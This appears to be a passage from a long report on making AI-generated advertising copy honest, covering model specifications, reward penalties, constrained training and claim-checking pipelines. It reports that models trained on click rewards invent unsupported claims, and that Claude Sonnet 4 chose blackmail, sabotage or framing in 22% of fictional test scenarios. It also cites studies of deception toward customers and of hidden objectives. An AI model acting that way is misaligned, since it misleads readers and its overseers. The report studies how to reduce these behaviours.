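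The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to maintain the fact file. A shop with 5,000 products may have nothing but its product pages. It could use strict support for most products and require documents wherever a false claim could do serious harm. Wei and colleagues report that Baidu already applies stricter criteria to claims about returns or credit in financial advertisements and to health advertisements, where its system blocks claims about treatment, diagnosis or medication that lack sufficient evidence. A light that cyclists rely on in traffic would belong in the stricter group too.

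### What model developers say about persuasive writing

A company that writes a specification adds to rules the model's developer has already set. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. Honesty is one of its five main values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users and developers can still ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want this just because it expects them to like the result.

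Persuasive copy is therefore acceptable on request. In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) noted beside an example about taxes that "most persuasion is permitted by request". It also banned a model from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission. Copywriters select and emphasise all the time, so it matters whose agenda the model is following. When it leads with the Lark's brightness, it is following the shop's agenda with the shop's knowledge.

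Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rules that neither developers nor users can override now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, which could affect advertising. These rules should keep a model from following an instruction to advertise a false deadline, but only if the model can tell that the deadline is false.

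Anthropic reaches a similar result differently, by separating sincere assertions from performative ones in the constitution for its Claude models. A sincere assertion is a claim the model puts forward as true in its own voice. A performative assertion is one that both sides understand isn't a direct expression of the model's views. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay the user requested isn't a lie by the model.

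Neither document can replace a company's own specification, because general principles don't settle whether "20 hours" needs the words "on flash". Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

### Whose assertion the copy is

Between the model and the shop, it makes sense to treat copy as performative. When the model drafts "The only light you'll ever need", it isn't giving the shop owner its own opinion of the Lark. The same model may be writing for a rival shop that afternoon. If every line were its sincere assertion, it could hardly promote both lights, and it couldn't write fanciful copy about the moon planning to retire.

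The reader isn't part of that arrangement. Commuters know that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, so they discount its enthusiasm, but they still take "20 hours at full brightness" as a factual claim by the shop. If the figure is made up, some will end up riding home in the dark. A human ghostwriter who invented it would have helped the client mislead readers, even without lying to the client. The duty to readers depends on what they will believe and risk, regardless of who counts as the speaker.

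A specification can ask the model for both the copy and a note that matches each claim to a document in the fact file. The copy is performative, but the note is a sincere statement to the shop owner. If the model writes in the note that the laboratory report supports "fully waterproof" when it does not, the model has made a false statement in its own voice, and the developer's honesty rules apply directly.

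The distinction becomes less useful when the model talks to shoppers directly. A customer who asks a shopping assistant which light to buy may take the answer as advice, even if the shop has told the assistant to promote the Lark. The previous Model Spec allowed developers to give a model a point of view, but OpenAI made an exception where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT. In those settings, outside customisation was not allowed to introduce biases or omissions that could make it harder for people to form informed opinions. A shop's assistant should at least make clear that it is trying to sell products.

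### What an advertiser may change

An advertiser can waive protections that exist for its own benefit but not those that exist for the reader's, and this rule is enough to decide most requests for exceptions.

| Subject | The advertiser's choice | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Selling points | Which ones to lead with | Each needs evidence |
| Price | Whether to mention it | Any price includes all unavoidable fees |
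| Deadlines | Whether to run a real offer | No deadline without a price schedule |
| Testimonials | Which genuine reviews to quote | No invented customers or altered meanings |
| Limits | How to word them | Those covered by the omission rule stay in |
| Tone | Plain, funny, formal or excited | No shaming or guilt |

An advertiser may always make the rules stricter, for example by banning superlatives or refusing to use deadlines at all.

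The fixed rules must be kept where the advertiser can't edit them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI lets developers direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the developer's limits. A company that runs a copywriting tool can therefore put the fixed rules in its own instructions and let the shops that use the tool set tone and emphasis. But if a shop connects to the model directly, the shop is the developer, and only OpenAI's limits apply to it.

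A business owner's written confirmation is reasonable evidence for things the owner directly controls, such as prices, stock and where the work happens. Small shops don't have a document for everything, and it would be excessive to demand one for "We assemble every light in our Leeds workshop." But the owner's word isn't enough for claims about how a product performs, what it does for people's health or how it compares with a rival. If an advertiser responds to a request for evidence with "Trust us, it's waterproof" instead of a test result, the claim should stay out of the copy.

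Of the fixed rules, advertisers are most likely to dispute the ban on guilt, because the law often allows appeals to guilt. Writing a rule for fear is even harder, since bicycle lights exist because riding unseen is dangerous. "Drivers can't avoid what they can't see" gives a commuter a relevant reason to buy one. "Will your children be waiting up for you tonight?" uses the same danger but adds no information about it or the light. A workable rule is that copy may mention a risk if the product reduces it and the shop can show that it does, but may not bring in the reader's family to make the risk feel worse. Reviewers will still disagree about some lines, and those should go to a person rather than a model.

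## Building honesty into generation and training

A company can apply its honesty specification at five points between the shop's brief and the finished copy. The examples in the table are for the Lark bicycle light.

| Where the rule applies | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions tell the model what it may claim | Almost none | The model usually complies, but sometimes writes "storm-ready" anyway |
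| Facts supplied | The model gets the fact file with the brief | Somebody has to keep the file correct | The file is wrong, or the model combines two facts into a false claim |
| Filters | Software removes bad examples before training and bad copy afterwards | Honest copy that the filter also removes | The copy makes a false claim in words that aren't on the list |
| Penalty in the reward | Training lowers the score of copy that fails a check | A training run, and a judge that can score every text | Extra clicks outweigh the penalty, or the check misses the claim |
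| Hard constraint | Software inserts the figures itself, or blocks any text that fails | Stiffer copy, or no copy at all | A correct figure appears in a misleading sentence |

Microsoft and Baidu have both combined several of these methods.

### Instructions and facts

An instruction in the prompt is easy to change but weak on its own. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* made unsupported claims even though their prompt told them to stay true to the product description. Wei and colleagues got a similar result with a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave it detailed quality rules and a few examples, and 56% of its descriptions passed a check that the landing page supported every specific claim. The pass rate rose to 59% when the model criticised and revised its own drafts, and to 68% when it also had search results and comments from Baidu's judge models.

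Giving the model facts about a product removes one reason for it to invent them. But if its only source is the shop's product page, and that page falsely describes the product as "fully waterproof", the model will probably repeat the claim.

Murakami and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which researchers replaced names in advertisements with placeholders. The model wrote the placeholders, and software put the names back. A shop could do the same with figures. The model would write "BRIGHTNESS for HOURS", and software would fill in both from the fact file. The model then can't invent a number, but it can still pair the flash setting's 20 hours with the high setting's 800 lumens.

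### Microsoft's phrase checks

*DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system that wrote search advertisements from advertisers' web pages and supplied about 4% of the advertisements on Bing. Its model sometimes added popular offers, such as "Free Shipping" or "15% Discount", that weren't on the page. The team studied errors that human judges had found and made a list of risky phrases. Software checked these phrases, along with brand names and web addresses, against the landing page. The team used these checks to remove bad examples from the training data and to reject bad advertisements that the model wrote.

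| Source of the advertisements | Supported by the landing page, according to human judges (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Advertisers | 92.7% (±1.9) |
| Model without checks | 91.1% (±2.1) |
| Model with checks on training data | 95.6% (±1.5) |
| Model with checks on output | 95.6% (±1.7) |
| Model with both | 97.0% (±1.3) |

The model probably learned the habit from advertisers, whose own copy failed about 7% of the time. An advertiser who knows that delivery is free may promise it in an ad without mentioning it on the page. A model that imitates such ads learns to promise free delivery that the page doesn't mention, whether or not it is true.

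The output check rejected about 15% of what the model wrote. If that figure and the table describe similar advertisements, roughly two-thirds of the rejected ones were supported. Microsoft could tolerate these rejections because other models and text copied directly from the page supplied replacements, but they would affect a small company with only one model more.

In a five-day live test, DeepGen's click-through rate was 13.28% higher than that of a system that copied text from the page. The share of clicks where people went back within 20 seconds was also 5.27% higher. Checking claims against the page therefore doesn't guarantee that visitors will find what they expected.

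### A phrase penalty in the reward

A filter on output removes bad copy but doesn't teach the model to stop writing it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, had earlier built a list of restricted phrases into the training reward of another Bing system. They found the common words and word pairs that most raised the predicted click rate, then decided by hand which to restrict. The model lost reward if it used a restricted phrase that appeared in neither the landing page nor the advertiser's own copy.

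| Model | Predicted click rate | Advertisements that broke a phrase rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | 0.290 | 7.42% |
| Trained on clicks without the phrase penalty | 0.357 | 84.00% |
| Trained on clicks with the phrase penalty | 0.312 | 0.49% |

Without the penalty, almost every advertisement contained words like "official" and "free". Adding it left the model with only a third of the gain in clicks that a click model had predicted, so most of the predicted gain had depended on phrases the rules restricted.

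The penalty worked well on the phrases it covered, but human judges still found inaccurate information in 5.2% of the trained model's advertisements, about ten times the share that broke a phrase rule. Before training on clicks, 6.6% of the model's advertisements contained inaccuracies. The list mainly kept click training from making the copy much less accurate, and it had no effect on claims it didn't cover.

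### Judge models in the reward

A language model can judge the meaning of a claim, so developers no longer have to rely on phrase lists. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Baidu that rewards ad copy for predicted conversions per impression, the right length and format, varied wording, and semantic quality. Copy has high semantic quality if it is correct, relevant and at low risk of exaggerating or misleading.

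The team added these rewards one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps. With rewards for length and format only, semantic quality was 0.881. Adding a reward for predicted conversions reduced it to 0.658. Adding rewards for variety and semantic quality raised it to 0.935, but predicted conversions fell from 0.450% to 0.184%. That was still more than the 0.128% without any reward for conversions.

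In live tests, the full system produced 9.19% more conversions per impression than Baidu's older model. A model that Baidu had fine-tuned on successful advertisements and combined with output filters produced 5.25% more than the older model. The full system's copy also passed Baidu's automated risk screening more often, at 94% against 83%. Because the two systems differed in several ways, the test doesn't show what the quality reward contributed, but conversions still rose with the reward in place.

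### INTERACTOR

Baidu's INTERACTOR, in use since late May 2026, also gives the writing model comments that it can use to revise. Wei and colleagues built it for the longer descriptions under search advertisements. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a user's search and the advertiser's landing page. It can ask Baidu's search engine for background, and receives the top result.
2. It writes a draft.
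3. Two judge models assess the draft. One checks whether it includes useful knowledge that answers the search, and the other checks its claims against the landing page. Each returns a pass or fail with written reasons.
4. The model revises the draft using those reasons.

The system allows three turns, so a model that starts with a search can write one draft and one revision. In training, the model makes eight attempts at each advertisement. The reward for each attempt is a weighted sum of the two verdicts and the predicted CTR of the final version. Baidu updates the CTR prediction model daily with new click data.

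| System | Faithfulness | Predicted CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to write in a single turn, with the same rewards | 0.726 | 12.3% |
| Several turns, with verdicts but no written reasons | 0.706 | 12.3% |
| INTERACTOR, previous draft | 0.798 | 12.5% |
| INTERACTOR, final version | 0.872 | 12.4% |

Faithfulness here is the share of descriptions that pass the landing-page check. In the second row, extra turns didn't help when the judge returned only a verdict. Feedback that "free shipping" isn't on the page lets the model remove the phrase, but a verdict alone doesn't identify what to fix.

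The final revision raised faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points and lowered predicted CTR by 0.1. Rewarding only the final version doesn't seem to have taught the model to write poor drafts that were easy to improve, since the draft before that revision was already more faithful than the single-turn model's copy.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. Wei and colleagues used a different judge model for evaluation, DeepSeek-V3.2, but gave it the same rubric as the training judge. Judgments based on that rubric matched those of human annotators a little over 80% of the time, so some of the gain could come from learning to satisfy the rubric. When Baidu's human evaluators compared 400 descriptions from each system, INTERACTOR's share of top grades was 7 points higher. If about half the descriptions earned that grade, the true difference could be anywhere from almost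 nothing to 14 points. The grade covers overall quality and doesn't measure honesty separately.

In a live test with over 60 million impressions, INTERACTOR raised Baidu's advertising revenue by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13% to 1.40%. The test compared two complete systems, so it can't show that honesty caused the increase, but the more faithful system is unlikely to have reduced Baidu's revenue. The test didn't show whether advertisers sold more.

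### Why unfaithful copy survives a large penalty

Wei and colleagues give the weights in the reward as 1, 2 and 5. If these apply to knowledge, consistency and predicted CTR, the order in which the paper lists them, the reward is

$$r = K + 2C + 5p$$

where $K$ and $C$ are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $p$ is the predicted CTR. A description that passes both checks and has a predicted CTR of 12.4% scores 1 + 2 + 0.62 = 3.62. If it fails on consistency, it loses 2 points. Since $2/5 = 0.40$, it would need 40 percentage points more predicted CTR to make up the loss, or 52.4% in total. With the weights in any other order, the failure would still cost at least 20 points of CTR.

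No plausible headline gains that much from a false claim, but about 13% of INTERACTOR's final descriptions fail the consistency check. There are several likely reasons.

Training compares eight attempts at the same advertisement. If all eight fail on consistency, they all lose the same 2 points, so training reinforces the ones that score better on knowledge and predicted CTR. All eight are most likely to fail when the landing page contains few facts, which is also when the model has the strongest incentive to invent some.

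The verdict is also all or nothing, so a draft with one unsupported phrase scores no better on consistency than a draft with five, and training doesn't reward partial improvement. If the judge misses an unsupported claim, as it did with the piano seller's limited-time discount, the draft isn't penalized, and even a tiny gain in clicks can reinforce the claim.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't eliminate false claims this way. Because training penalizes the model for straying from the reference model, a lower reward makes a text rarer but not impossible. The model also has to submit something even if its last allowed revision still fails.

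Baidu therefore runs a separate risk-control process before publication. It deletes 4.3% of INTERACTOR's health descriptions and 2.7% of its financial ones. In the evaluation, 14.1% of health descriptions and 7.7% of financial ones failed the consistency check. If these figures describe similar copy, most descriptions that fail the check are still published. Some of them may be true, since a shop's page doesn't mention everything the shop offers. The process removed all of the more than 10,000 samples that people had marked as unsuitable, but that test doesn't show how much acceptable copy it deletes.

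### A cap on misleading copy

With a fixed weight, the company chooses a price for misleading copy and finds out later how much of it the model writes. The alternative is to choose the acceptable amount and let training find the price:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Here $r$ is the predicted response, such as clicks, and $c$ is 1 for a misleading text and 0 for any other. The average of $c$ is the share of misleading texts, and $\tau$ is the cap on that share. To solve the problem, training subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round:

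$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{c} - \tau)\big)$$

The measured share of misleading texts is $\hat{c}$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. $\lambda$ rises while the share is above the cap and falls once it is below, but never drops below zero. Wang and colleagues at Baidu also started from a constrained problem, but found it hard to solve directly at scale, so they combined everything into one reward.

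*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that for any fixed $\lambda$, the best model has the same exponential form as the one for a click reward, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. If misleading texts have a reward advantage of $d$, their share after training is therefore given by

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{(d-\lambda)/\beta}$$

Suppose 2.3% of the reference model's texts are misleading, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the judge makes no mistakes. The table compares three methods for a small and a large advantage.

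| Method | Misleading share if $d$ = 0.1 | Misleading share if $d$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 6% | 32% |
| Fixed penalty of 0.2 | 0.9% | 6% |
| Cap of 1% | 1%, with $\lambda$ at about 0.185 | 1%, with $\lambda$ at about 0.385 |
| Clicks only, then rejecting every failing text | None, but 60 texts in 1,000 are wasted | None, but 320 texts in 1,000 are wasted |

A fixed penalty of 0.2 works well until the advantage grows, which could happen whenever the company retrains its click model. With the cap, a measured share of 6% would raise the multiplier. If $\eta$ is 2, the multiplier goes from 0.2 to 0.3 after one round, to about 0.33 after the next, and continues towards 0.385. If misleading copy stopped attracting clicks, the multiplier would fall again, while a fixed penalty would stay the same and discourage honest copy that the judge wrongly failed.

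Rejection is the only method in the table that reduces the share of misleading texts to zero, but it depends completely on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge always misses the same fifth of misleading claims and wrongly fails 5% of honest texts. When the advantage is 0.3, rejection leaves about 64 misleading texts among 710, or 9%. An unlimited penalty from the same judge would also leave 9%, because the claims it misses never incur the penalty. Using one judge for both training and rejection therefore adds little protection. The final check should use a different judge or human reviewers.

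Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the adjustable multiplier for language models in *Safe RLHF*, where they used it to limit harmful answers rather than misleading advertisements. They compared it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and the moderate ones improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did. After three rounds of training, each with new data, the share of harmful answers to their test questions had fallen from 53% to 2.45%. The model was small and started out very unsafe, so a current copywriting model would have much less room to improve.

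Dai and colleagues asked people to rate helpfulness and harm separately. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. A company that collects ratings of copy should likewise ask raters separately whether it is appealing and whether it is misleading.

### What a cap can't guarantee

A cap limits only the average, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes in criticizing the method. Suppose a platform publishes 975 jacket advertisements and 25 vitamin advertisements. If five in each group are misleading, the overall rate is 1% and the platform meets its cap, even though a fifth of its vitamin advertisements are misleading. The platform can address this by setting a separate cap for each sensitive category. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*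 (2026) gives the general form, with one multiplier for each constraint.

Training towards a cap also doesn't prove that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that it will. The company needs to test new copy that wasn't used in training. If reviewers find nothing misleading in 300 randomly chosen texts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of misleading copy is below about 1%. One misleading text among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

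The way many training algorithms combine rewards can also weaken the multiplier. They add up the rewards for each attempt, subtract the group's average and divide by its spread. In a group of two, scores of 0 and 1 then give the same result as scores of 0 and 2, so a text that passes two checks may get no more reward than a text that passes one. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by standardising each reward separately before adding them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that when the rewards are added first, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of all the other rewards. A company that raised the penalty for false deadlines could unintentionally weaken its penalty for false prices. The paper also solves this by standardising first.

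### Training on reasons

A model that learns to avoid a list of forbidden lines may still mislead people in other ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with more serious misconduct. In fictional situations where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time.

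The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding the ethical reasons for the behaviour to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

Another dataset achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens, although it contained no such situations. In its conversations, people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model gave careful answers in line with Claude's constitution. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

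None of these experiments involved advertising, but they suggest how a company could train a copywriting model. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, which would include inventing "free shipping". Implied claims are too varied for direct training, so the training data could instead explain why "800 lumens. Up to 20 hours of light" would mislead a commuter, and include conversations in which shop owners ask whether a line is fair. The company should then test the model on products and types of claim that it left out of the training data, because a good result on familiar examples may mean only that the model has learned those examples.

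Evidence from commercial settings is weaker. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, one model made false claims to customers in 21% of conversations before further training that rewarded honest outcomes, and in 17% to 18% afterwards. The true effect could be a fall of 20 points or a rise of more than 10. The training didn't teach the model reasons for honesty, so it doesn't directly test the approach in *Teaching Claude Why*.

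Training a model to report its own mistakes may also help. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) finds that models trained to admit errors became more honest in very different situations, including when asked about hidden objectives. Developers could train a copywriting model to mark unsupported claims in its note to the shop owner. How training data affects honesty more generally is still mostly an open question, according to the paper.

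Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages bad behaviour. Training on clicks alone would give a model such a reward, even if the company had first taught it why misleading copy is wrong. The company would still need a penalty or a cap during click training, and should repeat its honesty tests afterwards.

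## Checking copy before it is published

Even a model trained with an honesty penalty writes some misleading copy, so a company also needs to check each advertisement before it runs. Suppose the copywriting model submits this draft for the Lark bicycle light: "See and be seen. 800 lumens, up to 20 hours of light, charging cable included. Riders love it. £35 this week." The checker, usually a second language model, has the draft, the fact file and the honesty specification. People handle the cases it can't settle.

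### Splitting the draft into claims

The checker first lists what the draft asserts about brightness, battery life, the cable, riders' opinions and the price. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft method that does this for long chatbot answers. Its language model discards anything nobody could verify, works out what unclear words refer to, and splits the rest into claims that make sense on their own.

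One test for whether a claim has lost important context is whether restoring the context would change the verdict. "The light lasts up to 20 hours" is true on its own, but it becomes false with "at 800 lumens" added, which most readers would assume from the words just before the claim.

Claimify sets aside a sentence with two possible meanings if the context doesn't settle which is right. An advertising checker should list both meanings instead, because an American advertiser is liable for any reasonable reading that is false. Even deciding which sentences contain factual claims takes practice. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, three annotators scored 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final round.

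Implied claims need a separate check. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a text's implied meaning includes whatever human readers would typically infer, so checking only strict logic will let some misleading text through. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) looks for misleading news by comparing what a reader would conclude from the headline and picture with what they would conclude from the full article.

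For the Lark, a model could write down what a commuter would believe after seeing only the advertisement, and then what they would believe after also reading the fact file. Any belief that becomes less favourable goes on the list of claims. *What's Left Unsaid?* also separates cases that a new headline would fix from those where the picture creates the false impression. If a photograph shows the Lark working at the bottom of a pond, the shop needs a different photograph. This check will still miss any implication that the model doesn't include among the commuter's beliefs.

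### Matching claims to evidence

The checker next finds the document relevant to each claim and judges whether it supports the claim. Even if the checker's judgment is sound, the search can return the wrong document. For a claim about battery life at full brightness, a search for "hours of light" might return a report on the flash setting or on last year's model.

Compound claims are easy to approve by mistake. *FaithLens* (2025) gives the example of a claim that two American laws prohibit deceptive advertising, when the source document mentions only one of them. The claim fails because half of it has no support. "800 lumens, charging cable included" fails for the same reason, since the packing list doesn't include a cable.

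Some checkers give the whole text a score instead of judging each claim. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested this approach at the travel company Expedia. In one experiment, GPT-4 graded five-sentence summaries of customer conversations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. Accurate summaries averaged 4.90. Changing a fact in one sentence lowered the average to 3.23, but adding an invented fact to one sentence lowered it only to 4.13.

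Additions such as "free shipping" are a common fault in advertising copy, and a company that published everything scoring at least 4 would have let many of them through. Judging each claim separately avoids this, because the true sentences can't raise the score of a false one. GPT-4 was also stricter when it had to explain its grade, giving summaries with an invented fact in every sentence an average of 1.29 instead of 2.16. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the exact scores matter less than these differences.

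Jing and colleagues also found that the models marked down expressive adjectives in property descriptions, even though the writing model was allowed to use them. The checker's instructions must therefore include the specification's rule on puffery. No checker at this stage can detect a fault in the evidence itself, such as a laboratory report with the wrong figures.

### Disclosures and pressure

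The checker then compares the draft with a list of disclosures required for the product and market, such as unavoidable fees. A text-only checker can confirm that the disclosures are present, but not that they are readable on a phone.

Some disclosures depend on facts outside the copy, such as whether someone was paid to post it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models could identify Instagram advertisements with labels such as "#ad" removed. The best model had an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of advertisements found with the share of flags that were correct. Scores fell by more than 0.1 on ambiguous posts. Giving GPT-5 nano the full advertising code with explanatory notes made it more cautious about flagging posts, and it found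 86% of the advertisements instead of 91%. A company checking its own campaign knows whom it paid, so it should give the checker that information.

To catch undue pressure, the checker looks up each deadline and stock figure in the shop's records and checks the wording against the rules on guilt and shaming. "£35 this week" fails because the price list shows no planned change. This check is weakest on tone, since a line can follow every written rule and still sound bullying.

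### Publish, revise or ask a person

If every claim passes, the advertisement can run. If a claim fails and the fix is obvious, as with the cable, the checker returns the draft with the reason. The revised draft then has to go through the whole review again, because a revision can introduce a new false claim. After two failed revisions, the draft should go to a person.

Some claims, such as "clinically proven", should go to a person every time. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) cites research showing that consumers often put too much trust in such labels, even when the evidence is weak. Wrongly approving one is therefore especially harmful, and judging a clinical trial takes expertise.

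The usefulness of human approval depends on the question reviewers are asked. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025), annotators accepted more than 97% of model-written advertisements, and the most common reason for rejection was irrelevant copy. Their guidelines came from marketing staff and covered criteria such as engagement and keywords, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence of honesty. Reviewers need to see the disputed claim next to its source document, with a specific question to answer.

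### A multi-stage checker at a bank

In January 2026, Purpura and colleagues published a test of a two-stage system they developed at Capital One. The first stage searches 460 requirements for those that apply to a marketing email. The best version selected 50 per email and found 89% of the relevant ones on average. In the second stage, a language model takes one requirement at a time and decides whether the draft breaks it.

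For the second stage, the team compared ways of training two small models, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Half the test cases broke the requirement, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The smaller model never did noticeably better than that. The table gives the larger model's results.

| Training method | Explains before deciding | Accuracy | Violations caught | Flags that were right |
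|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | No | 53.2% | 35.7% | 54.9% |
| Imitating example answers | Yes | 52.2% | 34.5% | 53.4% |
| Reward for the right verdict | No | 51.0% | 36.0% | 51.5% |
| Reward for the right verdict | Yes | 54.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Reward for the right verdict and for resembling a model explanation | Yes | 61.1% | 74.1% | 58.8% |
| Reward for resembling a model explanation | Yes | 66.5% | 74.0% | 64.4% |

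The best version was not directly rewarded for being right. Purpura and colleagues suspect that a model can learn more from an explanation than from a single "true" or "false". The reward counted word sequences that the model's explanation shared with the example, so it may also have taught the model to imitate the examples' writing style.

An accuracy of 66.5% is too low for unsupervised use, and Purpura and colleagues intend the system to assist human reviewers. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 41% of compliant cases. If the two stages make independent errors, the full system would catch only about 66% of violations (0.89 × 0.74).

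Running 50 checks on each email can also produce many false flags, even if each check is rarely wrong. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of compliant emails and the errors were independent, about 40% of fully compliant emails would get at least one wrong flag, because 0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.6.

All the test cases were synthetic. A larger language model rewrote compliant drafts to break a requirement, changing as little as possible, and then repaired them. The team discarded any draft whose label the larger model didn't confirm. The accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with the larger model, not with compliance staff, and the test leaves out any violation that the larger model failed to recognise.

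Researchers invent violations partly because real ones take a lot of reading to find. To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, they need roughly 250 misleading advertisements. If 2% of real copy is misleading, people would have to read about 12,300 advertisements to find that many. A company can reduce the work by collecting past complaints and rejected drafts, but these include only faults that somebody noticed.

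### Benchmarks based on advertising rules

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real decisions. The advertising part uses 126 rulings by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority. The researchers used image generators to turn each case into pictures that broke the rule, then edited the violation out of some of them to make acceptable versions.

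Eight leading models caught between 37% and 97% of the violations. Gemini 3.0 Pro caught the most, but its F1 score was only 70 out of 100, which suggests that it also flagged many acceptable images. Kim and colleagues then broke each rule into yes-or-no questions joined by "and", "or" and "not", and had software combine the answers. This raised the F1 score of a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, to 75, from 57 when it received only the rule and the picture.

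*EVADE-Bench*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), tests models on copy from sellers who are trying to get past a checker. Its 2,833 Chinese texts advertise products such as slimming aids and height supplements, and many disguise banned claims with misspellings or hints. On text, experts chose at least one correct label 69% of the time, and the best model 55%. The researchers had removed every item on which all their models agreed, so both figures are much lower than they would be for ordinary copy.

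When Xu and colleagues merged overlapping rules into one clearer list, the best model's score for getting every label right rose from 32% to 55%, although the instructions became several times longer. Both benchmarks suggest that a company can improve a checker by rewriting its rules before paying for a larger model. Both tested models older than those on sale in December 2026, and neither gives the model an advertiser's evidence. They test whether a model can apply a rule to what it sees, and doing that wouldn't reveal that the Lark comes without a cable.

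### What rare errors do to a good checker

Suppose a company produces 10,000 advertisements, of which 200 (2%) are misleading. Its checker catches 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 650 advertisements, of which 160 are misleading and 490 are honest, and misses the other 40 misleading ones. Only about one flag in four is correct, because honest advertisements far outnumber misleading ones.

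If half the advertisements in a test were misleading, 94% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Benchmarks with many violations therefore make checkers look more reliable than they will be in practice. A checker with the error rates from the Capital One test would flag about 4,170 of these 10,000 advertisements, and 148 of those flags would be correct.

Most checkers can score each advertisement, and the company chooses the threshold for flagging one. The table shows three thresholds for an invented checker, assuming a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag.

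| Threshold | Misleading ads caught | Honest ads flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Misleading ads missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 (60%) | 98 (1%) | 218 | 55% | 80 | 11 hours |
| Medium | 160 (80%) | 490 (5%) | 650 | 25% | 40 | 33 hours |
| Low | 190 (95%) | 1,960 (20%) | 2,150 | 9% | 10 | 108 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds about half an hour of work for each additional misleading advertisement caught, and lowering it from medium to low adds two and a half hours. The second change could be worthwhile for advertisements for loans or medicines, but probably not for socks, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category.

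Real models differ by this much even without adjustment. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *BLM-Guard* that, on a benchmark of short video advertisements, Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 58% of violations, and 83% of its flags were right. InternVL3-8B caught 96% of violations, but only 46% of its flags were right.

Reviewers who see three wrong flags for every correct one may start dismissing flags by habit. If they wrongly cleared a tenth of the 160 correct flags, 56 misleading advertisements would run instead of 40. The company can measure how often reviewers make this mistake by adding some known misleading advertisements to the queue.

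The flags also become less reliable as the copywriting model improves. If the share of misleading copy fell to 0.5%, the medium threshold would still raise about 540 flags, but only 40 would be correct. A manager might conclude that the checker had got worse, although its error rates hadn't changed.

### Why a clean sample proves little

To find out what the checker misses, people have to read copy that it passed. As with the test of a cap on misleading copy, finding nothing in 300 randomly chosen advertisements shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. The reason is that if the true rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean sample would be

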